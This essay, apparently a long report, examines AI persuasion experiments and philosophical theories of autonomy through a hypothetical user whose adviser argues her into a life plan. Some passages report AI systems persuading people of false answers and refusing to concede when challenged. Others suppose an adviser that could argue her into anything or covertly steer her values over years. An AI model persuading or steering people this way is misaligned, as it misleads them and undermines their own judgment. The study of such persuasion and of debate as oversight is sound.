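Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics or logic answered more accurately, but the AI persuaded them just as often. Those who scored high on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thinking, resisted somewhat better. That advantage is uncertain, because *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), which exposed people to AI arguments repeatedly, linked a high need for cognition with greater susceptibility. Perhaps effortful thinking helps people find contradictions in puzzles, but on social questions mainly makes them absorb more of the argument.

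### Whether the reasons do the work

None of this shows whether people are persuaded by an adviser's reasons or just by its recommendation. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate the two with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

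The first of their three studies, with 189 people in the UK, presented advice written by GPT-4o as the work of either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. People rated the philosopher as more reliable but followed the advice equally in both cases. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a survey of 6,896 people in 12 countries, similarly found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still adjusted their judgments toward the AI's advice. In the second study, 490 people first asked their own questions of an AI that gave either sensible or useless answers. For example, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. When the AI later gave advice about the dilemma, the useless version was as persuasive as the sensible one.

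The third study varied the reasons the AI gave. The AI advised 663 people to take the selfish option, which in the laptop story meant selling it to the stranger. One group read sensible reasons, such as what an extra $100 could pay for. Another read only the recommendation, followed by a neutral retelling of the story to make up the length. A third read absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

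The bare recommendation moved people about seven points out of 100 towards the selfish option. Adding sensible reasons moved them slightly further, but the difference could be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved people about seven points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this backfire, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. They conclude that people defer to advice one piece at a time, provided that nothing in it looks obviously wrong. They also cite an independent study by Krügel and colleagues, in which adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma made no difference to its influence.

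People who had read the sensible reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers had not moved detectably further than those of people who had read no reasons. So if Ines reports that the argument changed her mind, she may be sincere but wrong about what changed it.

The conclusion about deference is a little stronger than the result supports, though. A study that finds no difference between two groups can easily have missed a small one. And the people who read no reasons could think of their own, because everyone knows what an extra hundred dollars is good for and why one keeps a promise to an uncle. The recommendation may have prompted them to give more weight to one of those reasons.

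This also suggests how the result can fit with the finding that more information persuades more. A chatbot discussing UK policy can offer dozens of facts that the listener has never heard, whereas four sentences about a laptop contain hardly any, and new facts may persuade people when familiar considerations don't. A less flattering possibility is that people in both studies were judging how competent the advice looked instead of weighing the reasons. A mass of claims might persuade because it seems competent, and an absurd reason, such as the one about squirrels that tell fortunes, might put people off because it seems incompetent.

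The third experiment by Jones and colleagues counts against pure deference, at least on factual questions. Some participants had a conversation with the AI, and others saw only a one-line hint with its answer. In the final round, where participants began with a confident and correct answer, 42% changed their minds after the conversation and 17% after the hint. The conversation was therefore more persuasive than the recommendation alone, but the AI argued for a wrong answer every time, so all of the extra persuasion misled people.

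True answers had a greater advantage in earlier rounds. After conversations with the AI, people who got no feedback adopted its answer in 81% of disagreements when it was true and 48% when it was false. Hints worked about equally poorly in both cases, so explanations helped true answers much more than false ones. People seem to respond partly to how good the reasons are, which is more than deference would give them but far less than Ines needs to trust her own conviction.

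### Arguing back

Someone who can't judge an argument by reading it may still learn something by arguing against it. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, describes experiments in *From People to Prompts* (2026) in which participants discussed questions of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. This seems to be because they regarded an AI's position as fixed and saw little point in trying to change it.

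Other studies have found no effect of the label. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs equally whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. The first study by Landes and colleagues also found no difference between ChatGPT and a philosopher. These results may be compatible with Tomaino's, because he compared the AI with an ordinary participant, whom people feel free to contradict, while the other two studies compared it with an expert. The philosopher's advice was also a fixed text that participants could not reply to. If this explanation is right, people treat a chatbot roughly as they treat an expert, even on an everyday topic like jogging.

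The magazine Reason reports another result that fits Tomaino's. In a debate experiment, people moved closer to their opponent's view when they believed the opponent was an AI. But the participants were guessing whether it was an AI, and an impressive argument might have led them both to guess that it was and to change their minds.

Arguing back can sometimes reveal that an AI's answer is false. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI gave up the answer it was supposed to defend in 8% of conversations when that answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. A concession was therefore an almost perfect sign that the answer was false. Concessions were also more likely when the participant had disagreed from the start. However, they all came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions that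 produced the most concessions.

These systems had instructions to defend a position, but a model can also refuse to back down in ordinary work. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's answer to a business case. The model defended its answer more strongly as they pushed harder. If Ines objects to the wetland and her adviser has a good reply to every objection, the adviser may be right, or it may be one that never concedes. She has a better chance of telling which if she also raises a few objections she knows are bad and sees whether the adviser treats them differently.

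### Two advisers on opposite sides

Ines might do better to have a second AI argue against the first. Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Two advisers defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only one adviser, who may be defending the wrong answer.

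Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) as evidence that the truth has an advantage in structured debate. Khan and colleagues found a stronger advantage in debate than Jones and colleagues did with single advisers, and they found that in consultancy, where one adviser argues unopposed, the advantage shrank as the adviser became a better debater. If this holds generally, listening to one adviser gets riskier as advisers improve, which makes a rival adviser more valuable.

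A rival adviser would be especially useful against omissions. One assigned to argue for the music, for example, would have every reason to supply the points for composing that the first adviser had left out. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked somewhat like this, with one AI rebutting another's claims one by one. But those experiments probably overstate how well a rival would work, because the researchers also told participants which AI to believe.

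The finding about quantity gives some reason for caution. If people are partly swayed by the number of claims, the faster and more talkative adviser has an advantage whether or not it is right, so it would be sensible to give both sides the same number of words. Two advisers built from the same model could also share a mistake, and then neither would challenge it.

Debate experiments also need questions with known answers, so that researchers can score the judge. Ines's question about her next ten years has no known answer. A debate might reveal to her that she is in Case D, but it could not show that the side she finally preferred had won on the merits.

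### From a rating scale to ten years

The experiment closest to Ines's situation concerns personal choices. In UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), one of the researchers describes how GPT-4 and human persuaders tried to influence people's lifestyle decisions. The AI wrote eight sentences for every two from a human. It also offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands or universities to attend, and people found it more pleasant to talk to. The human persuaders were better at asking questions about the other person. Choosing a university can shape a life, but someone can agree in a chat that a university sounds like a good idea without going on to spend four years there. None of these experiments followed anyone into a long project that an AI had argued for.

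Laboratory experiments could exaggerate the danger. Researchers pay participants to read long messages about questions they may never have cared about, and changing their minds about a topic like sourdough has no consequences for them. Effects seem smaller where people have firmer views. Scientific American reports that when an AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,000 Americans, it moved their preference by only a couple of points out of 100. Ines would also have months to change her mind, and friends who would tell her bluntly that she was being foolish.

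The evidence could equally understate the danger. Most participants spoke to an unfamiliar adviser for a few minutes, while Ines's adviser has known her for a long time and will keep advising her. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect that otherwise fades. The models were also far less capable than a superior adviser. GPT-4o, used in both the conspiracy and the laptop experiments, was already old when the results appeared.

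The experiments record agreement, confidence, a choice between two answers, or what participants did with a pound, but not whether participants approved of having changed their minds. Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a policy question might be glad of the change, indifferent to it, or annoyed on learning what produced it. The researchers told many participants afterwards that the arguments had come from an AI instructed to persuade them, and some learned that the conclusion was false. The researchers could have asked then whether participants still approved of the change.

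## Whether the endorsement is one's own: theories of autonomy tested on the adviser

Someone who learns that an AI set out to persuade her may still be glad she changed her mind, or may want her old opinion back. John Christman thinks this reaction largely determines whether the new attitude is her own. Other philosophers give it less weight and look at how well the attitude fits the rest of her mind, whether the influence bypassed her judgment, which reasons would have led her to the opposite view, or whether she will answer for the attitude when someone objects.

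None of them discusses Ines, so we usually have to infer a verdict on her from their stated conditions. Some write about moral responsibility for actions, which differs from ownership, so their conditions can tell us only so much about her.

### Wholehearted approval

On Harry Frankfurt's view, an attitude is a person's own if she is wholeheartedly behind it and it is reasonably well integrated with her other attitudes. If those conditions are met, Frankfurt says, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele, *Moral Responsibility*, 2025). Ines is wholehearted in all four cases, so the endorsement is hers in all four. It might be poorly integrated early on, if she still woke up with melodies in her head and resented the mud. But that could happen in Case A too, so poor integration doesn't explain why anyone should worry more about Case D.

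Alfred Mele thinks history does matter. In his main kind of example, an exceptionally nice person has worked hard to become that way, and manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent. She wakes up wholeheartedly committed to her new values. Mele finds it easy to feel that she isn't responsible for what she does that morning, though he allows that some people will reject this verdict in the end.

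Cases B and D are harder to distinguish than the killer and an ordinary villain, because they differ only in what the adviser could have done instead. A historical theory can distinguish them only if what the adviser could have done counts as part of how an attitude arose.

### Learning how the plan arose

Christman's current theory can count them. In his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, as Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets it out, a person is autonomous with respect to a basic value or commitment if:

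1. she is able to form effective intentions on the basis of it;
2. she can in general reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
3. she would not be alienated from it if she reflected on it at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how it arose;
4. nothing would distort that reflection.

Christman splits the third condition in two. A person is alienated from a commitment if she feels and judges that it can't remain part of an acceptable story of her life. Slight regret isn't enough, because she must feel constrained by the commitment and decidedly want to repudiate it.

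An earlier version of the theory, from 1991, was easier to satisfy. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes it as requiring that the person did not resist a desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection also had to be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Ines paid close attention to the adviser and did not resist, so she would satisfy this version in every case.

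Under the later version, Ines would find nothing unwelcome when she reflected on Case A. In Case B, she would learn that she could not have spotted a subtle flaw in the argument. Most people could probably accept that, since they sign mortgages without being able to spot every subtle flaw. In Case C, she might find it harder to tell a story of her life in which somebody else picked the main project. In Case D, she would learn that the adviser could have made her equally happy with the opposite plan. She might be appalled, or she might say that she could also have married someone else and been happy with him. Both reactions are sane, but under Christman's test the endorsement is her own only if she has the second, even though the conversation is the same.

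That may be acceptable, since ownership is a relation between a person and her own life. A worse problem arises if Ines takes her unease to the adviser. The adviser tells her that her love of music came from a piano teacher who might just as well have taught tennis, that nobody's attitudes have much better origins, and that she should ask instead whether she likes the life she now has. These are fair points, and Frankfurt might have made some of them. Ines feels better and now passes Christman's test, but the adviser could presumably have made her feel worse just as easily.

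Christman's last condition forbids distortion, but a good argument is not normally a distortion. Saying that this one distorts her reflection because she can't check it would assume an answer to the question Case B raises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy describes how hard it is in general to identify which influences on a person's reasoning undermine her autonomy without already relying on the idea of autonomy.

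Quante frames the difficulty as a dilemma about the imagined reflection. If Ines reflects by her own standards, the adviser may have altered those standards. If she reflects by standards that hold for people in general, we learn little about her in particular. Weimer (2009) similarly objects in *Beyond History* that a person's present state of mind determines how she would react. Someone whose values were implanted by brainwashers would judge the brainwashing by those values.

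Repairing the theory by having Ines reflect by the standards she held before the conversation would be too strict, because a man who had stopped drinking would then have to justify the change by the standards he held as a drinker. A more modest repair would require her acceptance to last when the adviser isn't there to support it, and Christman's phrase about a variety of conditions gives some warrant for this. Ines could partly carry out the test herself by spending a month away from the adviser and telling the whole story to friends who compose.

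She would also need an accurate account of what persuaded her. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman concedes that requirements of self-reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. In the laptop experiment by Landes and colleagues, for example, people credited reasons that had made no detectable difference to their answers, so Ines may well have to ask the adviser for that account.

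Quante argues, against Christman, that autonomy depends on the capacity to evaluate oneself, whether or not the evaluation is favourable. If Ines were dismayed to learn that she was in Case D, her dismay would be an exercise of autonomy, not a sign that she had lost it. Quante proposes treating people's attitudes as autonomous until someone raises a specific challenge. By that rule, the endorsement in Case B probably counts as autonomous, because almost everyone relies on arguments they can't fully check. In Case D, the adviser's power gives Ines a specific reason to reopen the question.

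### Whether an overmatched capacity has been bypassed

Mele's condition depends on how Ines came to have an attitude and whether she can shed it, not on how she would feel. According to Weimer, Mele counts an attitude as compelled, in a technical sense, if a person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and if this has left her practically unable to shed it. Those capacities include assessing and revising her values and identifying with them after informed reflection. She is practically unable to shed an attitude if she can't bring about the conditions that would free her from it and they won't come about otherwise. The attitude isn't compelled if she arranged the bypassing herself. It also isn't compelled if she had other values that would support it, unless those values also came from bypassing she didn't arrange and she is practically unable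 to shed them.

The adviser's argument seems to have engaged these capacities. Ines considered it, compared it with what she wanted, and drew a conclusion. Even in Case C she used these capacities to decide whom to trust. Her earlier wish to make something that goes on mattering also gives the wetland some support. So Mele's condition does not count against ownership in any of the four cases. It doesn't establish ownership either because, as Weimer points out, it describes only one way an attitude can fail to be autonomous.

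Someone might object that a person can use a capacity without affecting the outcome. A night watchman may carefully examine every visitor's papers, but if he can't tell a forged pass from a genuine one, his care makes no difference to who gets in. Ines's scrutiny in Case D is much like his. The adviser bypassed her capacity if bypassing means making it irrelevant to the outcome, but not if it means leaving it out of the process.

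Mele's examples of brainwashing fit either meaning. His remark that the capacities may be "relatively modest" suggests that he does not expect people to be powerful reasoners, which favours the narrower meaning. The broader meaning would also count too many cases as bypassing. For example, if a tourist believed a correct railway timetable but would have believed any other, the the broader meaning would imply that the timetable had bypassed the tourist's capacities.

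Even under the broader meaning, Case D would probably pass, because Ines can lose her enthusiasm for the wetland in an afternoon by asking the adviser to argue for the music. In Case B that argument wouldn't persuade her, so her new plan is harder to get rid of. Mele's condition is therefore easier to meet in Case D, the more suspicious case. A critic could reply that Ines doesn't control a desire if she needs the adviser who gave it to her to remove it. But Mele requires only that she can bring about the conditions that would free her, and she can do that by asking.

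In his recent work Mele describes a set of circumstances that would remove responsibility, including a sudden and radical change of values to which the person did not consent, and earlier values that ruled out even wanting to do what she now does. Ines is far from this after one conversation about one decade. She would come closer if the adviser argued her out of one value after another for years, until she cared about none of the things she used to. But that change would not be sudden, so Mele's description would not settle whether she was responsible. *The trouble with externalist compatibilist autonomy* (2006) argues that his theory fails to solve the problem of covert control that does not constrain people, in which they willingly do what the controller wants. A patient adviser with a plan for Ines would be a good example of such control.

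The theory does remove one worry about Ines's endorsement, which is that she didn't work out the argument herself. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of values, each of which she can shed. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason why she couldn't hold those values autonomously, although she did nothing to form them.

### Which reasons would have moved her

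John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), look at the process that leads to an action and at how it would respond to other reasons. For someone to be morally responsible for the action, the process must satisfy roughly three conditions:

- It would lead her to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern. Someone who thinks £1,000 is too much for a concert ticket should think the same of £2,000.
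- In at least one possible situation where she had sufficient reason to act differently, it would lead her to act differently for that reason.
- The process is her own, because she has taken responsibility for it. As Mele explains, this means seeing herself, on appropriate evidence, as someone whose choices have effects and whom others may fairly praise or blame.

Ines easily satisfies these conditions in all four cases. She would give up the wetland if the ground turned out to be full of unexploded shells, or if her sister fell ill and needed her. She also couldn't put all the blame on the adviser if her new pond flooded a neighbour's cellar.

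A narrower question is whether her preference for the wetland over the music responds to reasons. In Case D she would have been equally convinced either way, which suggests that it doesn't, but doesn't quite show it. Suppose we vary her circumstances a hundred times, so that the wetland is the better choice in fifty cases and the music in the other fifty. An honest adviser works out the better choice in 95 of them and argues for it. Ines goes along each time, so her preference matches the reasons 95 times. If the adviser instead tosses a coin to decide which side to defend, she goes along just as before but is right only about 50 times.

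The verdict therefore depends on whether the adviser is part of the process by which Ines decides. If it is, her preference is highly responsive to reasons whenever the adviser is honest and able, even in Case D, and unresponsive only when something like a coin toss determines which side the adviser argues for. If the process is just her own assessment of whatever argument she hears, she fails in both versions of Case D and does only a little better in Case B. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for where one process ends and another begins. A walker who navigates by compass surely uses a process that includes the compass, but nobody chooses which way the needle points, whereas someone can choose which side the adviser argues for.

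Their third condition may help. Ines could take responsibility for relying on the adviser, much as she might for relying on her own bad memory, if she knew what she was relying on. If she doesn't know that the adviser can argue her into anything, she lacks the evidence she needs to make this way of deciding her own.

Responsiveness may not be necessary for ownership. According to the Stanford entry, Othello would be the author of the killing even if he had been too jealous to take in the evidence.

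### Answering the engineer

Andrea Westlund, who co-wrote that entry, has her own theory, in which autonomy depends on how Ines treats challenges, such as the dinner guest's claim that the new bypass has lowered the water table. An autonomous person holds herself answerable for her commitments, so she believes she owes a response to a legitimate challenge, though she need not win the argument. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) says that answerability includes some humility, because the person accepts that she may be unable to defend some of her commitments.

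In Case B, Ines would pass if she told the engineer that she had no answer and would find one. She would begin to fail if she said that the adviser must have thought of it. Westlund calls deference deep when a person hears every challenge as addressed through her to someone else. Such a person may argue well, but she doesn't expect herself to. Ines is most at risk of this in Case C. Even there she might pass, because Westlund allows that someone can be highly committed to deferring to another person and still hold herself answerable for that commitment. In Case A, she could fail if she checked everything and then dismissed the engineer.

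Westlund's theory also offers the most favorable reading of Case D. Westlund says that when a person holds herself answerable for a commitment, this "domesticates" any obscure outside processes that helped shape it, because she can now review them along with the commitment. A commitment that nobody has challenged can also be autonomous, provided the person would respond in the right way if somebody did.

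A superior adviser could still undermine this stance by preparing Ines too well. Suppose it gives her a convincing reply to every objection her friends are likely to raise. She enjoys the arguments and wins them all, but stops considering that she might be wrong. Westlund thinks excessive confidence can threaten autonomy, and describes one fictional character as "too confident in the arguments" supporting his values to be answerable for them.

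The book chapter *Answerability* argues that answerability may suffice for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, and *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy* (Pisani 2024) objects to making it the only criterion. Westlund has come to think that being self-governing and having attitudes that belong to one's identity don't always go together. If so, Ines could be fully answerable for the wetland even if it is not much a part of who she is.

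### A project that suits her and a decision that is hers

These verdicts differ partly because "autonomy" covers more than one value. Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* distinguishes non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is having the final say. A committed dieter who gives in to a dessert has sovereignty without non-alienation. If his son takes the dessert away, what he eats fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say.

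Enoch thinks full autonomy requires a connection between the two, so that a person's life fits her commitments because she had the final say. He compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke and so falls short of the full achievement. His main example is a man who keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon. To help him, the owner of his cafeteria places the bacon away from eye level. The man can still take it, and by not taking it he stays true to his commitments. Yet a good explanation of why he didn't take it has to mention the owner.

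The wetland may suit Ines's deepest commitments in all four cases, and work won't start unless she agrees. The cases differ in why she chose it. In Case A, a good explanation is that she thought it over and this is what she cares about, whereas in Case D the best short explanation is that the adviser argued for it. She would have agreed to whichever plan the adviser defended, so the project could suit her perfectly without the choice having been effectively hers.

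Enoch thinks that informing people and engaging their reason leaves them far more autonomy than nudging them does, and defenders of the adviser will say that it persuaded Ines rather than nudged her. But he says in a note that his diagnosis does not depend on exploiting anyone's irrationality. He imagines someone who waits until after dinner, when his spouse is more willing to compromise, to bring up holidays. Even if she reasons better then, his timing arguably reduces her autonomy. If so, good reasoning doesn't guarantee that Ines's decision was her own. It also matters what her reasoning contributed to the outcome.

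This could go too far, because a friend who mentions a forgotten fact also helps explain what someone decides. Enoch deals with such cases by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. A choice is more autonomous the more the person's own say explains it. When a friend reminds Ines of a fact she can check, her judgment explains why the fact moved her and why a falsehood would not have. In Case D, her judgment explains very little of why she now prefers the wetland.

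Whether the wetland suits Ines may also be less clear than it looks. Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a music lover who can't become a great composer and comes to prefer a career in philosophy. If she has learned that composing requires more sacrifice than she thought, her change of mind is ordinary. But she may prefer philosophy only because it hurts to go on wanting what she can't have. That pain is a reason to stop wanting music, but it doesn't make philosophy any better. Enoch doesn't think this flaw in her reasoning by itself makes the preference less her own. Ines's adviser told her that her music was unlikely to last. She may have come to love the wetland, or mainly found a way to stop minding about the music.

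The table lists the verdicts. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows directly from what the author says about such cases. The others are inferences.

| Theory | Case A: can check | Case B: can only follow | Case C: takes its word | Case D: could have gone either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Own* | Own* | Own* | Own* |
| Christman | Own | Probably own | Own, unless relying on the adviser's word alienates her | Own, unless the adviser's power over her alienates her |
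| Mele | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out, unless overmatched means bypassed and she is stuck with the plan |
| Fischer and Ravizza (applied to the preference, not to responsibility) | Own | Own if the adviser is part of how she decides | As in B | As in B, but not own if chance picked the side |
| Westlund | Autonomous if she answers for it | Autonomous if she answers for it | Not autonomous if she leaves all the answering to the adviser* | Autonomous if she answers for it |
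| Enoch | Close to fully autonomous* | Less autonomous | Less autonomous, but more so if she chose knowingly to trust it | Least autonomous |

### The adviser as a better-informed Ines

The case for ownership is stronger if the adviser tells Ines only what she would tell herself with enough knowledge. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton holds that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. His example, from *Moral Realism* (1986), is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

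Railton's account concerns a person's good, but it suggests an argument about ownership:

1. A fully informed Ines would want the actual Ines to want the wetland.
2. What a fully informed Ines would want depends on the actual Ines's own character and dispositions, with ignorance and error removed.
3. A desire that has this source, and that she also endorses, is her own.
4. So the desire for the wetland is her own, whoever brought it to her attention.

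This would cover every case in which the adviser is right about her, including Case D. It also explains why a good adviser can seem to reveal what a person wanted all along. Railton insists that a person's good must be able to engage her, because a good that did not move her even when she was rational and informed would be alien to her.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) casts doubt on whether such a fully informed person could exist. To compare two lives, the informed Ines would need to know what each is like from the inside. But the character of some lives depends partly on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish life lived in ignorance of what the wider society offers. Someone who remembered a dozen other lives could not experience it in the same way. Ines could sample the lives one at a time and forget each before the next, but this doesn't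 obviously help, because she would then have to recover all those memories at once and still judge fairly. The informed Ines might also see her actual self as people see someone with severe brain damage, and conclude that such a limited creature would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why the informed self should have authority over the actual one. So much information and experience would change a person's character, and Ines might not recognise the informed self as herself or care what it wanted. In later work Rosati adds a requirement meant to prevent this. Roughly, what someone would want under idealised conditions bears on her good only if her ordinary self, when thinking clearly, would care about what she would want under those conditions.

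Ines may well satisfy the requirement if her idealised self is only modestly improved. Most people care what they would want if they knew more about soil, or had tried a year of each life. They may care much less about the wishes of a being who had lived forty lives and found string quartets as simple as nursery rhymes. And if the adviser argues Ines into recognising the authority of her idealised self, the problem with Christman's test returns.

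Moreover, the actual adviser can at best predict what that idealised, informed Ines would say, because it isn't a version of her and doesn't have her dispositions. In Cases B and C, she has to take the prediction on trust.

Even a perfect prediction would not establish the third premise. The surgeon who rewires Ines's brain overnight could pick exactly the desire her informed self would recommend, and the choice would still seem to be the surgeon's. Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that what a person would have agreed to can matter morally, and he uses his distinction between the two values of autonomy to work out when. That distinction shows what is missing in Ines's case, because her informed self's agreement is evidence that the wetland suits her but not that she decided on it.

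Ines can still have some ownership of the new plan, even when she can't check the argument for it. If she cared before the conversation about what she would want if she knew more, then following a trustworthy adviser partly carries out her own wish. How much ownership she has depends on how much authority she has given the adviser, and on whether she would notice if the adviser stopped deserving it.

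### What would make it more her own

If ownership comes in degrees, as Enoch's account of autonomy suggests, a doubtful endorsement can become more one's own, though a change that counts as an improvement under one theory may be no improvement under another.

On Frankfurt's view, time helps because the wetland can become integrated with the rest of Ines's life, though having sold a piano and run up a large bill for ditches could also make her wholehearted. On Christman's view, her acceptance becomes more credible if it has lasted through wet winters and dull ones. Weimer adds that a person must keep control of an attitude after acquiring it. He imagines Beth, who deliberately became a heroin addict as an experiment. She would have the willpower to stop if she judged it best, but the drug has left her unable to form that judgment. For Weimer, ongoing autonomy requires the ability to recognise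 when new evidence warrants reviewing an attitude, to review it rationally, and to act on the result.

Ines in Case B can't always recognise such evidence, as the engineer's remark showed. Weimer discusses an arrangement that might suit her. A woman partway through the same experiment doubts her own judgment and decides to reconsider only if her husband asks her to. This may be reasonable, but she must still be able to notice evidence against relying on him, such as his becoming an addict himself. Similarly, Ines could let the adviser tell her when to think again, as long as she would react properly to learning that a land trust was paying it.

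Rival advice adds most on Fischer and Ravizza's view, because it could give Ines reasons that the first adviser left out. For Enoch, the first adviser explains less of her decision if it has survived a skilled opponent, though if she always agrees with whoever spoke last, the order of speaking explains the decision instead. Westlund would welcome the challenge but doesn't require it. On Frankfurt's view, a rival might even make the endorsement less Ines's own, since it could leave her torn. This strange result suggests that being wholehearted is worth less when nobody has tested it.

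Prior consent matters a great deal to Mele, because bypassing that a person arranges herself doesn't count against her autonomy. Enoch gives it some weight too. He imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door saying that it nudges people towards salad. Someone who reads the sign and walks in has made a decision that helps explain why he eats salad, so he loses some autonomy, but less than a diner who doesn't know about the nudging. Ines would be in the same position if she had read an honest notice saying that the adviser could probably convince her of anything. Defenders of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls substantive independence are stricter, and deny that someone under another's command is autonomous even if she put herself there freely. The entry's objection is that this would limit autonomy to ways of life that a particular theory approves of.

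Freedom to reverse the choice is the most disputed of the four. Mele's condition allows for it, because an attitude that a person can shed is not compelled. Christman doesn't require it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Persons*, he thinks some commitments define people so completely that it would be unrealistic to require that they be able to reject them. Frankfurt cites Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other, and Weimer agrees that Luther's values may still have been autonomous. Weimer would begin to doubt this if Luther had met reliable evidence that the biblical passages behind his views were forgeries, and either couldn't take it in or judged that he should change his values but couldn't.

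So Ines doesn't have to stay lukewarm about the wetland for the decision to be her own. Keeping the piano for the first two years would be sensible, but it would protect only her ability to go back to composing. She also needs to be able to find a reason to go back without the adviser supplying it. If she went back because the adviser had switched to arguing for composing, that decision would be no more hers than the first one.
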